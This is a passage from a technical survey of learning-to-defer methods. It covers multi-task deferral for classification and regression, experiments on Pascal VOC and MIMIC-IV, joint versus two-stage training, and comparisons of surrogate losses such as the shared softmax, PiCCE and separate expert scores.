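The researchers also varied the fee on the Jena series. The system consulted an expert in every round when there was no fee, in 60.6 percent of rounds at a fee of 0.8, and never at a fee of 6.4. It had the lowest cost of any method at every fee below 6.4, and at 6.4 it tied with the best of the other methods.

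## One deferral decision for classification and regression together

A hospital may want to predict both whether a patient will die and how many days the patient will stay. The first prediction is a class and the second is a number. The 2025 multi-task method of Montreuil and colleagues makes one deferral decision for both predictions, so the same agent gives both.

In some tasks, the classification and regression outputs belong together. For each object in an image, an object detector predicts a class and four numbers that describe the box around the object. If one detector supplied the boxes and another the classes, the system would have to match the classes to the boxes.

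The base predictor often has a shared *encoder*, a network $\phi$ that turns the input into a list of features, and two smaller parts called *heads*. The classification head $h$ predicts the class from these features and the regression head $f$ predicts the number, so $g(x)=(h(\phi(x)),f(\phi(x)))$. Each record has a true class $y$ and a true number $t$, and each expert $j$ predicts both, giving $m_j^{\text{cla}}(x)$ for the class and $m_j^{\text{reg}}(x)$ for the number.

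### Adding two kinds of error

The combined cost is a weighted sum of the two errors, plus the fee for an expert:

$$c_0=\lambda_{\text{cla}}\,1[h(\phi(x))\neq y]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,L(f(\phi(x)),t),$$

$$c_j=\lambda_{\text{cla}}\,1[m_j^{\text{cla}}(x)\neq y]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,L(m_j^{\text{reg}}(x),t)+\beta_j.$$

The *task weights* $\lambda_{\text{cla}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ set how much each kind of error matters. Because each agent has a single cost, the optimal rule and the $\tau$-weighted training loss still apply unchanged. That cost is a sum, so the optimal choice depends only on each agent's two expected errors, not on whether the agent tends to make both errors on the same patients.

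The weights can determine which agent receives a case. Suppose agent A misclassifies 10 percent of patients like this one and is off by 1.4 days on average, while agent B misclassifies 40 percent and is off by 1.0 day. Neither charges a fee, and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ is 1.

| Class weight | Unit of time | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | days | 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | B |
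| 2 | days | 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | A |
| 1 | weeks | 0.1 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.4 + 0.14 = 0.54 | A |
| 1 | hours | 0.1 + 33.6 = 33.7 | 0.4 + 24.0 = 24.4 | B |

B's error on the length of stay is 0.4 days lower and A's classification error is 0.3 lower, so the choice switches from B to A when the class weight rises above $0.4/0.3\approx1.33$. A hospital that picks A for this input is in effect treating one wrong prediction about death as worse than a 1.33-day error in the predicted stay. Measuring the stay in weeks has the same effect as raising the class weight to 7.

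For absolute error, changing $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ can exactly undo a change of unit. This doesn't work for the *smooth L1 loss*, which Montreuil and colleagues use for hospital stays. In its standard form, the loss for an error of size $d$ is $d^2/2$ if $d$ is below 1 and $d-1/2$ otherwise. Measured in days, a two-day error counts twelve times as much as a half-day error (1.5 against 0.125). Measured in hours, it counts about four times as much (47.5 against 11.5). Developers therefore have to choose the unit as well as the weight.

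A task's influence on the choice also depends on how much the agents' errors on it differ, so equal weights don't give the tasks equal influence. If every agent is equally bad at predicting the stay, the stay has no effect on the choice, however large the errors are. Dividing the numeric error by the spread of the true values, a common way to standardise a target, doesn't equalise the tasks' influence.

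Without fees, the deferral decision depends only on the ratio of the two task weights. Adding fees makes the overall size of the weights matter too, since doubling both weights has the same effect as halving every fee. Developers who store the class error and the numeric error separately can change the task weights as easily as the fees.

### When two agents would be cheaper than one

At equal weights, taking the class from A and the number from B would give a cost of $0.1+1.0=1.1$, compared with 1.4 for the better single agent. With no fees and an additive cost, splitting the tasks under ideal rules is never worse than using one agent for both, because the lowest class error plus the lowest numeric error is at most the lowest sum of the two errors for any single agent.

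If A is the base predictor and B is an expert with fee $\beta$, the loss plus any fee is 1.5 for keeping the case, $1.4+\beta$ for deferring all of it and $1.1+\beta$ for splitting it. Deferring all of it beats keeping it only for fees below 0.1, but splitting beats keeping it for any fee below 0.4. If A is also an expert, splitting requires a second fee, and it beats deferring everything to B only if A's fee is below 0.3.

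The choice also depends on how experts charge. A doctor who has read the patient's file can give the second estimate at almost no extra cost, which favours using a single agent for both. If the fee grows with the amount of work, asking for only part of the answer saves money. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) applies this to tasks such as labelling each word in a text with its part of speech. The expert labels only a few uncertain sentences, and the parts the model has completed can serve as context.

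Two independent deferral rules are enough to split the tasks between agents if fees are zero or each task has its own fee. If one fee covers both answers, the two decisions depend on each other, since an expert already consulted about the class can also give the number at no extra fee. A single rule could choose a pair of agents, one for each task, but three agents already make nine pairs.

### What a shared encoder adds to the guarantee

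The guarantee for the whole system includes the base predictor's excess cost. Montreuil and colleagues make explicit how a shared encoder affects this part of the bound. Write $C(\phi,h,f)$ for the expected cost of a predictor, and put hats on the parts that the first stage found. The excess cost then splits in two:

$$C(\hat\phi,\hat h,\hat f)-\inf_{\phi,h,f}C=\underbrace{C(\hat\phi,\hat h,\hat f)-\inf_{h,f}C(\hat\phi,h,f)}_{\text{head error}}+\underbrace{\inf_{h,f}C(\hat\phi,h,f)-\inf_{\phi,h,f}C}_{\text{encoder error}}.$$

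The head error is what better heads could save with the encoder as it is. The encoder error is what remains even with the best heads. With the deferral rule's own error, the bound becomes

$$\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(g,r)-\mathcal E^*_{\text{def}}+\mathcal M_{\text{def}}\;\leq\;\text{rule error}+\text{head error}+\text{encoder error}+\mathcal M_{c_0}(\mathcal G),$$

where the rule error is the term $\overline\Gamma(\cdots)$ from the earlier bound.

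In an invented example, two independent features are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The class depends only on the first feature, and the number to predict equals the second. The encoder can pass on only one feature. With equal weights and squared error, passing on the second is better. The number is then always right and the class is right half the time, for an average loss of 0.5. If the encoder passes on the first feature, the class is always right, but the regression head can do no better than predict 0, for an average loss of 1.

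Suppose the first stage found the encoder that passes on the first feature and a regression head that always predicts 0.2. The cost is $0.8^2$ or $1.2^2$ with equal probability, which averages 1.04. This exceeds 0.5 by 0.54, of which 0.04 is head error and 0.5 is encoder error. Retraining the heads would therefore remove at most 0.04 of the excess.

Two separate encoders could reach a cost of 0, so sharing an encoder raises the predictor's best achievable cost by 0.5. Neither the head error nor the encoder error includes this increase, because both are measured against the best predictor with a shared encoder. Here the increase appears in the minimizability gap $\mathcal M_{c_0}(\mathcal G)$, which is also 0.5 because at any single input some predictor with a shared encoder gets both answers right.

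The advantage of sharing is that the encoder learns from the labels of both tasks, which can reduce the error that comes from limited data. Let $D$ be the price of sharing, and let $\epsilon_{\text{shared}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{separate}}$ be the excess costs of the two trained predictors over the best of their kind. Sharing gives the better predictor if

$$D+\epsilon_{\text{shared}}<\epsilon_{\text{separate}}.$$

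If both tasks need the same features, $D$ is zero, so any saving in data is a gain. If they need different features and the encoder is too small for both, separate encoders eventually do better as the amount of data grows, because $D$ doesn't shrink.

Montreuil and colleagues also bound the difference between the average deferral loss on $K$ records and its expected value. The bound grows with the complexity of the deferral rules and of both heads, measured by how well each class of functions can fit random noise. The terms for the heads are unnecessary if the predictor is frozen and the second stage uses new records, because the predictor was not trained on those records.

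### Object detection on Pascal VOC

Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs for object detection. The three agents were versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and needed 12.2, 134.4 and 280.3 billion operations per image. The smallest was the base predictor. An image can contain several objects, so the rule assigned the whole image to one detector.

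The measure of quality was *mean average precision*. A detection counts as correct only if the name is right and the box overlaps the true box enough. For each kind of object, the average precision summarises how many detections are correct as the detector accepts less and less certain ones. Averaging over the kinds gives one score for naming and locating together. The score has no explicit task weights, but the required overlap has a similar effect, since raising it makes accurate boxes more important.

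The paper writes each detector's cost as its mean average precision plus a fee. Minimising that cost as written would favour the smallest detector even if the others were free, because it had the lowest precision alone, at 39.5 percent, compared with 43.3 for the medium detector and 52.8 for the largest. In the appendix, however, the rule sent every image to the largest detector at the lowest fee. Training must therefore have minimised something that falls as precision rises, such as one minus the precision.

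The table shows how the allocation changed with the fee for the largest detector. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures. The first of these is roughly the precision expected if images were allocated at random at the same rates. The second is the average number of operations, excluding those of the deferral rule.

| Fee | Precision (%) | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) | Random, same rates (%) | Operations (billions) |
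|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 280.3 |
| 0.05 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 51.8 | 260.7 |
| 0.10 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 46.4 | 151.6 |
| 0.15 | 44.2 | 68.1 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 41.9 | 69.0 |
| 0.20 | 42.0 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| 0.30 | 40.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.50 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 12.2 |

The largest detector's average advantage over the smallest is 13.3 points, so a rule that ignored the image and chose between these two would switch at a fee of 0.133. The learned rule shifts gradually. In the middle of the range it is two to three points more precise than random allocation, so it has learned something about which images benefit from a larger detector.

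At a fee of 0.15, the system was slightly more precise than the medium detector alone (44.2 against 43.3 percent) and needed about half as many operations. The learned rule used 69 billion operations per image, while choosing at random between the smallest and largest detectors would take about 107 billion to reach the same precision.

The gain is smaller when measured by the deferral loss. At a fee of 0.10, the rule's loss is 0.561, the sum of one minus the precision (0.509) and the average fee per image (0.052). The loss is 0.572 if every image goes to the largest detector and 0.605 if every image is kept. At a fee of 0.05, the rule's loss is almost the same as that of always using the largest detector. These figures are approximate because mean average precision is computed over the whole collection and doesn't break down exactly into a loss per image.

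### Predicting deaths and hospital stays

For the second test, Montreuil and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised records from more than forty thousand critical care patients. The system had to use the diagnoses and procedures from one hospital visit to predict how long that visit would last and whether the patient would die during the next one. Deaths are rare, so the researchers removed most of the survivors' records, leaving 5,995, of which 48.2 percent included a death. They trained on 80 percent and held out the rest.

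The base predictor used two compact transformers, a standard network design for sequences. The two experts were simulated. The researchers divided the patients into six clusters with similar records and decided which predictions each expert would get right in each cluster:

| Cluster | Expert 1 is right about | Expert 2 is right about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | both |
| 2 | death | neither |
| 3 | stay | neither |
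| 4 | death | stay |
| 5 | stay | death |
| 6 | neither | both |

Elsewhere, an expert always gave the wrong answer about death and a random length of stay. Neither expert charged a fee.

Montreuil and colleagues compared their rule with two earlier ones. The rule from Mao and colleagues (2023) accounts for only the class error, and the one from Mao and colleagues (2024) accounts for only the numeric error. All three assign each patient to a single agent. The equally weighted sum in the table is the share of wrong classes plus the smooth L1 loss.

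| System | Accuracy (%) | Smooth L1 loss | Sum | Model (%) | Expert 1 (%) | Expert 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0 | 1.45 | 1.85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 1 alone | 39.7 | 2.31 | 2.91 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expert 2 alone | 46.2 | 1.92 | 2.46 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Classification-only rule | 71.3 | 1.45 | 1.74 | 60 | 1 | 39 |
| Regression-only rule | 50.7 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 38 | 37 | 25 |
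| Combined rule | 70.0 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 66 | 12 | 22 |

The combined rule has the lowest sum, the kind of quantity it was trained to minimise, but it isn't the best at either task. Each of the other rules improves its own task without accounting for the other. The classification-only rule does no better than the model alone on length of stay, and the regression-only rule predicts deaths less accurately than always predicting survival, which would be right about 52 percent of the time.

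With the numeric weight at 1, the combined rule has the lowest cost of the three for any class weight between about 0.52 and 13, so the result doesn't depend on exactly equal weights. A hospital that considered a wrong prediction about death as bad as 20 units of numeric loss would do better with the classification-only rule, unless it retrained the combined rule with that weight.

The accuracies of the combined and classification-only rules are too close to rank. With about 1,200 held-out patients, an accuracy near 70 percent has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, which is as large as the difference between the two rules. The reported variation of 0.1 to 0.5 points covers only repeated training on the same split. The researchers also used the held-out patients to choose the best version of each rule, which probably makes all three results somewhat too good.

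The classification-only rule may also be weaker than it could be. Only expert 1 is right about deaths in clusters 2 and 4, yet the rule sent it just 1 percent of patients. Either those clusters are very small or the rule failed to identify them.

#### Using both rules at once

The results of Montreuil and colleagues suggest that deferring the two tasks independently can work better than deferring them together. They argue that it may perform worse because the experts have different knowledge for each task. But if a hospital used the classification-only rule to choose who predicts death and the regression-only rule to choose who predicts the length of stay, it would have an accuracy of 71.3 percent and a numeric loss of 1.18. Its classification error and numeric loss would sum to 1.47, compared with 1.58 for the combined rule. Splitting has so much potential here because in clusters 4 and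 5 the two experts know both answers between them, but no single agent does.

This experiment charges no fee for consulting an expert, so deferring the two predictions separately adds no penalty. A fee would favor the combined rule, which consults an expert for only 34 percent of patients. The two separate rules defer 40 and 62 percent of their predictions, so together they need up to 1.02 consultations per patient. If the rules stayed as they are, the combined rule would do better overall only at a fee of at least $0.113/0.68\approx0.17$. The experiment would support a single decision better if it had included such a fee, or a task where the two answers have to match, as in object detection.

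#### An expert who is always right

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also simulated a single expert who makes no mistakes. They presented the results as evidence that the system benefits from deferring complex cases. The table compares these results with those of deferring the same share of patients at random, which are calculated from the model's average errors.

| Fee | Deferred (%) | Accuracy: learned | Random | Smooth L1 loss: learned | Random |
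|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84 | 92 | 94 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 79 | 80 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The learned rule did no better than chance, so it did not identify the patients on whom the model does badly. Those errors may not be predictable from the records. The gains with the two specialised experts therefore probably came from recognising the experts' clusters. Random choice at the combined rule's allocation rates would have given an accuracy of about 54 percent and a numeric loss of 1.66, far worse than the combined rule's 70.0 percent and 1.28.

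The test also shows how much the scale of the costs matters. At a fee of 1.0, the rule deferred no patients, although the model's two errors add up to 1.85 on average. If the cost had been the plain sum of those errors, deferring every patient to the perfect expert would have given a much lower average cost. Either training used a smaller scale for the numeric error than the reported results do, or the rule failed to learn an easy decision.

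### What simulated experts can show

Simulated experts are useful for checking that a method works as intended. The researchers know where each expert is right, so they can test whether the rule finds those regions and how its decisions change with different fees and weights. They can also create conflicts between the tasks, as in clusters 4 and 5, that might be rare or hard to identify in real data.

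These results are weak evidence of how well a hospital would do with real doctors. The six clusters are computed from patient records, so the experts' strengths are largely predictable from the rule's inputs. A doctor's mistakes may depend on tiredness, or on something seen at the bedside that isn't in the record. Real doctors also don't make mistakes the way Expert 1 does. It is worse than a coin toss at predicting death, and because it is always wrong outside its clusters, reversing its answers there would make it perfect. The experiment also leaves out most of the survivors, so the class errors, and therefore the best allocation, would be different in an ordinary hospital population.

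The detectors in the Pascal VOC test are real models with their own patterns of error, so that experiment is better evidence for routing between models. To test deferral to doctors, researchers would need several doctors' predictions of both outcomes for the same patients, and the time each prediction took.

There is little later work on combined tasks. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2025) introduces SARD, a training method to protect deferral systems against deliberately manipulated inputs. The paper's guarantees also cover tasks that combine classification and regression. Judging by the citations in their 2026 work on expert-conditional advice, Montreuil and colleagues have since concentrated on other extensions, such as consulting several experts at once.

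## Training the predictor and the deferral rule together or apart

In the two-region example, freezing the more accurate predictor left the system with a cost of 0.2, although another predictor in the class would have reduced it to 0. One-stage training, which many papers call joint training, fits the predictor and the deferral rule together to avoid such excess cost. But it needs a model that developers can still train, and its usual loss functions have faults that get worse as experts are added.

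### What a specialised predictor can gain

A small model that has to answer every input spreads its capacity over all of them. If an expert will handle half the inputs, the model could do better on the other half by ignoring the expert's half. Charusaie and colleagues studied how much two-stage training can lose by not doing this. They assumed two labels, one expert without a fee, unlimited data and perfect optimisation in both stages.

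Their result uses the *VC dimension* of a class, the largest number of inputs on which its members can produce every possible combination of the two labels. Write $d(\mathcal G)$ for the dimension of the class of predictors and $d(\mathcal R)$ for that of the deferral rules. For any pair of classes, some distribution of cases and some expert make the loss from staging as large as it can be. Let $\Delta$ be this worst case for the most favourable pair of classes with the given dimensions. Then

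$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal G)+1}\;\leq\;\Delta\;\leq\;\frac{d(\mathcal R)}{d(\mathcal G)}.$$

The class containing only "always 1" and "always 0" has dimension 1, so the lower bound is one half. A variant of the two-region example comes close to this bound. Region A holds slightly more than half of the cases, and the expert is always right there and always wrong in region B. The first stage picks "always 1", so both the model and the expert are wrong in region B, and the loss is almost 0.5. With "always 0", the expert handles A, the model handles B, and the loss is 0.

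A linear predictor with ten features has dimension 11, so for some distribution and expert the loss is at least 1/12, or about 8 percentage points. For a large neural network, the lower bound is negligible. The upper bound applies only to the most favourable classes of the given dimensions, and other classes may do worse. If the rule and the predictor have the same dimension, the upper bound equals 1 and is uninformative.

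These are worst cases. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) points out that the two methods can perform similarly if the first stage happens to produce the same predictor as joint training.

### How much expert data each method needs

A particular doctor's judgments are harder to get than confirmed diagnoses. A clinic might have 100,000 photographs with a diagnosis but only 1,000 that its dermatologist has also judged. Two-stage training can fit the predictor on all 100,000 and the deferral rule on the 1,000. Joint training in its plain form can use only the 1,000 for both.

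Charusaie and colleagues compared the resulting error bounds. Each bound contains a term for the difficulty of learning the predictor, which typically shrinks as the square root of the number of records grows. In the clinic, this term would therefore be about ten times smaller for two-stage training. The terms for learning the rule depend on the 1,000 complete records under both methods, so the number of complete records needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate.

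The comparison assumes that the class contains the Bayes-optimal predictor. Specialisation then has no benefit, so the result describes the conditions that suit two-stage training best. When the model is small and expert answers are scarce, the first is a reason to train jointly and the second is a reason to train in two stages. Developers can also start joint training from a predictor already fitted to the large set, but the bounds do not cover this compromise.

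### Why the best pair is hard to find

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest version of the joint problem, with two labels, a linear predictor and a linear deferral rule. They proved that, even if some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error noticeably below one half unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a wide range of problems thought to be intractable.

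The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The system then answers 1 only where the predictor answers 1 and the rule does not defer. Each condition holds on one side of a flat boundary, so learning the system amounts to learning the intersection of two half-spaces, which is already known to be hard.

The predictor and the deferral rule are each easy to find once the other is known. With the right predictor, the rule only has to separate the inputs where only the predictor is right from those where only the expert is right, which linear programming can do quickly. The same method finds the predictor if the right rule is known. Two-stage training does not benefit from this because its first stage trains the predictor to be the best on all inputs, and that may be the wrong predictor to combine with a deferral rule.

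For small problems, Mozannar and colleagues wrote the exact task as a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For $n$ records, it has $2n$ yes-or-no variables, which mark whether each record is deferred and whether the model errs on it. On 1,000 artificial records where the best possible test error was 7.5 percent, the program had a test error of 11.2 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for the best earlier method.

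For larger problems they proposed a smooth loss. Give every label $k$ a share $q_k$ and the single expert a share $s_1$, all adding up to one. The loss is

$$-2\log\big(q_y+1[m_1(x)=y]\,s_1\big).$$

If the expert is wrong, only weight on the correct label lowers the loss. If the expert is right, weight on either the label or the expert lowers it equally, so the predictor does not have to fit inputs that the expert handles. Training with this loss gave an error of 17.8 percent on the artificial records above. The loss is realizable-consistent for classes closed under scaling. Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether it is also Bayes-consistent, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong later proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that it is.

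#### Does specialisation pay on real data?

Mozannar and colleagues tested a version of this loss that also encourages the predictor to fit every input. The table compares it with the older shared-softmax loss, described below, and with two methods that train the predictor without regard to the expert. One of these estimates the expert's chance of error and defers when the model is more likely to be wrong. The other defers when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. In CIFAR-K, the simulated expert is perfect on five of the ten classes and guesses on the rest. The last row is the average over nine tasks with human answers, calculated from the reported accuracies.

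| Data | New joint loss (%) | Shared softmax (%) | Separate, errors compared (%) | Separate, threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, perfect linear pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-K | 79.5 | 78.5 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
| Nine human tasks, average | 86.5 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 86.6 |

The new loss is clearly better on data where specialisation helps. With human answers, the four methods are within about a point of each other, and the plain threshold has the highest average. Four of the nine tasks use the same small image collection at different noise levels, so the ranking means little. The regression results are similar, with one-stage training usually ahead but by small margins. Mozannar and colleagues themselves recommend first trying the method that compares separate error estimates.

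The 62.1 percent on CIFAR-K is weaker evidence against freezing the predictor than it looks, because most of the shortfall must come from the deferral rule. A threshold on an ordinary predictor reached 74.7 percent. If the two ordinary predictors were about equally good, a better rule could have recovered at least 12.6 of the 17.4 points between 62.1 and 79.5.

### One set of shares for labels and experts

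Most one-stage methods descend from the loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020. A single network scores every label and every expert, and one softmax turns all the scores into shares. With $J$ experts the loss is

$$L_{\text{shared}}=-\ln q_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}1[m_j(x)=y]\,\ln s_j.$$

The loss rewards the correct label and each expert who is right, and the option with the largest share is chosen. As before, let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability of label $k$ and $\alpha_j(x)$ the probability that expert $j$ is right. With $U=\sum_j\alpha_j$, the target shares are $\eta_k/(1+U)$ and $\alpha_j/(1+U)$. These shares have the same order as the probabilities, so the loss is Bayes-consistent.

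The shares are poor estimates of the probabilities themselves. With one expert, the target share is $\alpha_1/(1+\alpha_1)$, so a fitted share $s_1$ implies that the expert is right with probability $s_1/(1-s_1)$. A fitted share of 0.6 would mean a probability of 1.5. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, a 2022 paper by Verma and Nalisnick, pointed out this problem and proposed a separate yes-or-no score for each label and each expert. This gives valid probabilities for the experts, but the label probabilities no longer have to add up to one.

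Adding experts also flattens the shares. Suppose the most likely label has probability 0.8 and each expert is right 75 percent of the time. That label's target share is $0.8/1.75\approx0.46$ with one expert and $0.8/7\approx0.11$ with eight. Liu and colleagues think this flattening caused the decline of the ImageNet classifier described earlier, because small differences between shares are harder to learn.

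That explanation is incomplete, since the ratios between the labels stay the same. Write $Q$ for the total share of all labels and $p_y=q_y/Q$ for the correct label's part of it. Then

$$L_{\text{shared}}=-\ln p_y\;-\;\ln Q\;-\sum_{j:\,m_j(x)=y}\ln s_j.$$

The first term is the predictor's ordinary cross-entropy, regardless of the number of experts. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, joint training would not make the predictor less accurate. The harm arises because the same network also has to fit the other terms, which increase in number as experts are added and leave less of the network's capacity for the first term.

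The gradient shows which records dominate. If $n$ experts are right on a record, the slope of the loss in the score of any option is

$$(1+n)\times\text{its share}\;-\;1[\text{the option is right}].$$

When six of eight experts are right, the factor is 7, the sevenfold weight mentioned earlier. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier, Ng and Ooi, 2026) makes this calculation and notes that records many experts get right are usually easy. Training therefore concentrates on records where almost any choice would do, and neglects those where the choice between the model and an expert matters.

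#### What fees do to the shared loss

A consultation fee causes flattening even with one expert. To keep the weights nonnegative, developers have to subtract the costs from at least $1+\beta$ instead of 1, and every wrong label then gets a weight of $\beta$. Narasimhan and colleagues calculated the effect on an input where the expert is certain to be wrong. With $K$ labels, the target share of label $k$ becomes

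$$\frac{\eta_k+\beta}{1+K\beta}.$$

With 100 labels, one of which is certain to be correct, a fee of 0.1 gives the correct label a target share of 0.10 and each wrong label 0.009. With a fee of 0.5, the shares are 0.029 and 0.010. The ratio between the correct label's share and a wrong label's falls from 11 to 3, which leaves even a perfectly fitted network less room for error. The original loss of Mozannar and Sontag limits the costs more tightly, so the problem arises only on records where the expert is wrong.

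In the image experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues, high deferral fees made the jointly trained systems much less accurate than an ordinary predictor that never deferred. A fee should make a system defer less often, but it should not make the system's own predictor less accurate.

### Rewarding only one expert per record

PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the shared softmax but rewards only the correct expert with the highest score. The denominator in the targets becomes $1+V$, where $V$ is the probability that at least one expert is right. Since $V$ cannot exceed 1, the label with probability 0.8 keeps a target share of at least 0.4 however many experts there are.

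The table gives the percentage of cases the whole system got wrong. The ImageNet experts are simulated dog experts with separate specialities. MiceBone and Chaoyang are image collections with answers from several people. "One-vs-all" is the loss of Verma and Nalisnick extended to several experts. PiCCE can modify either loss.

| Data | Experts | Shared softmax | With PiCCE | One-vs-all | With PiCCE |
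|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Chaoyang | 8 | 3.35 | 2.04 | 2.48 | 1.02 |

Without PiCCE, adding experts made the system worse on all three collections, so the problem is not limited to simulated experts. PiCCE prevented most of this decline, though error on Chaoyang still rose from 1.22 to 2.04 percent with the softmax. Liu and colleagues left out methods that fit the deferral rule after training the predictor, because these need a further round of training. Those methods would have been the most informative comparison, since a frozen predictor cannot get worse as experts are added.

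PiCCE has its own fault. Training lowers the scores of correct experts who do not have the highest score, because the derivative of the loss with respect to such an expert's score is $2s_j$, which is always positive. In a synthetic test in the 2026 paper, a rare specialist was right on the same records as a rival. PiCCE never chose the specialist on those records, while the paper's own method chose it 99.4 percent of the time.

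The proof that PiCCE is Bayes-consistent requires a condition on the experts. Adding the best expert to any group of the others must do more to raise the chance that at least one is right than adding any other expert would. Liu and colleagues call this condition mild, but it can fail, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that half of the lesions in one kind of photograph are melanomas. One doctor calls all of them melanomas and a second calls all of them harmless. A third examines the patient and is right 60 percent of the time for either diagnosis, which makes the third doctor the best choice. But one of the first two is always right, so the whole reward can go to them, half each. If the third doctor has the highest score, the rewards split into 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The expected losses in the two cases differ only in the entropy of the split, which is 0.69 for the even split between two doctors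 and 0.95 for the three-way split. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the third doctor a share of zero, and the system is right 50 percent of the time instead of 60.

### Separate scores for labels and experts

The 2026 proposal by Montreuil and colleagues abandons the shared softmax. A softmax over the labels alone gives each label a probability $p_k(x)$. Each expert has a separate score, which a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, turns into a probability $u_j(x)$ of being right. With $t_j=1$ if expert $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

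$$L_{\text{sep}}=-\ln p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(t_j\ln u_j+(1-t_j)\ln(1-u_j)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the total weight of the experts. The minimum is at $p_k=\eta_k$ and $u_j=\alpha_j$, the two sets of probabilities that the Bayes-optimal rule compares. The system keeps the case if the largest $p_k$ is at least as large as the largest $u_j$.

The slope of the loss with respect to expert $j$'s score is $(\lambda/J)(u_j-t_j)$, so a correct answer always raises that expert's score, whatever the other experts did. A record doesn't get extra weight when many experts agree on it.

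#### The bound

The paper proves that

$$\text{excess deferral loss}\;\leq\;\max\Big\{2\sqrt2,\;\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\,\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}}.$$

If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of experts, the factor in front stays constant, whereas the corresponding factor for the shared softmax is $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$. Part of this advantage arises because the dependence on $J$ moves from the factor into the surrogate excess. Suppose the label probabilities are perfect and each expert's logistic loss is $\delta$ above its minimum. With $\lambda=1$, the surrogate excess is $\delta$ and the bound is $\sqrt{2J\delta}$. With $\lambda=J/4$, the factor falls to $2\sqrt2$, but the surrogate excess rises to $J\delta/4$, so the bound is again $\sqrt{2J\delta}$. For a given quality of the individual estimates, the guarantee still weakens as the number of experts grows.

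#### Results

On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a 12-layer residual network with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped heavily. The table shows the whole system's accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. The *asymmetric softmax* is an earlier loss that gives valid expert probabilities, which depend partly on the label scores.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
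|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Ordinary classifier, never defers | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |

Compared with never deferring, separate scores gained about one point, PiCCE lost about five, and the asymmetric softmax lost between 5 and 12.5. Mao and colleagues' 2025 one-stage loss scored 70.3 percent with every pool of experts. This loss raises the combined share of all correct options, and like the mean absolute error, it corrects confident mistakes slowly. Its classifier was right about 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes, so nearly all of the 70.3 percent must have come from the experts. If the experts were all about 70 percent accurate, they were far worse than the model without deferral, and the test mainly measures whether a method avoids losing accuracy by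 deferring.

CIFAR-10H adds real people's answers to the CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only the scores on top, with 5, 10 or 20 annotators. Separate scores gave the most accurate system each time, and their classifier was always at least 88.9 percent accurate. With ten annotators, the classifiers trained with separate scores, PiCCE and the shared softmax were practically equal, at 89.2, 89.0 and 88.8 percent. The asymmetric softmax classifier's accuracy fell from 89.0 percent with five annotators to 47.0 percent with twenty.

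Covertype is a table of land measurements from which models predict the type of forest. With five pretrained models as experts, the system with separate scores was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 for an ordinary classifier. But the system's own classifier reached 94.1 percent alone, so deferring lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The gain over the ordinary classifier came from better training of the predictor, perhaps because learning which experts are right also improved the layers the predictor shares with the deferral rule. Deferral failed to help even though an oracle choosing among the agents would have been 9.8 points better than the best single model. This may be because the rule compares the classifier's estimate with the highest of five expert estimates, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

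#### How close this comes to two-stage training

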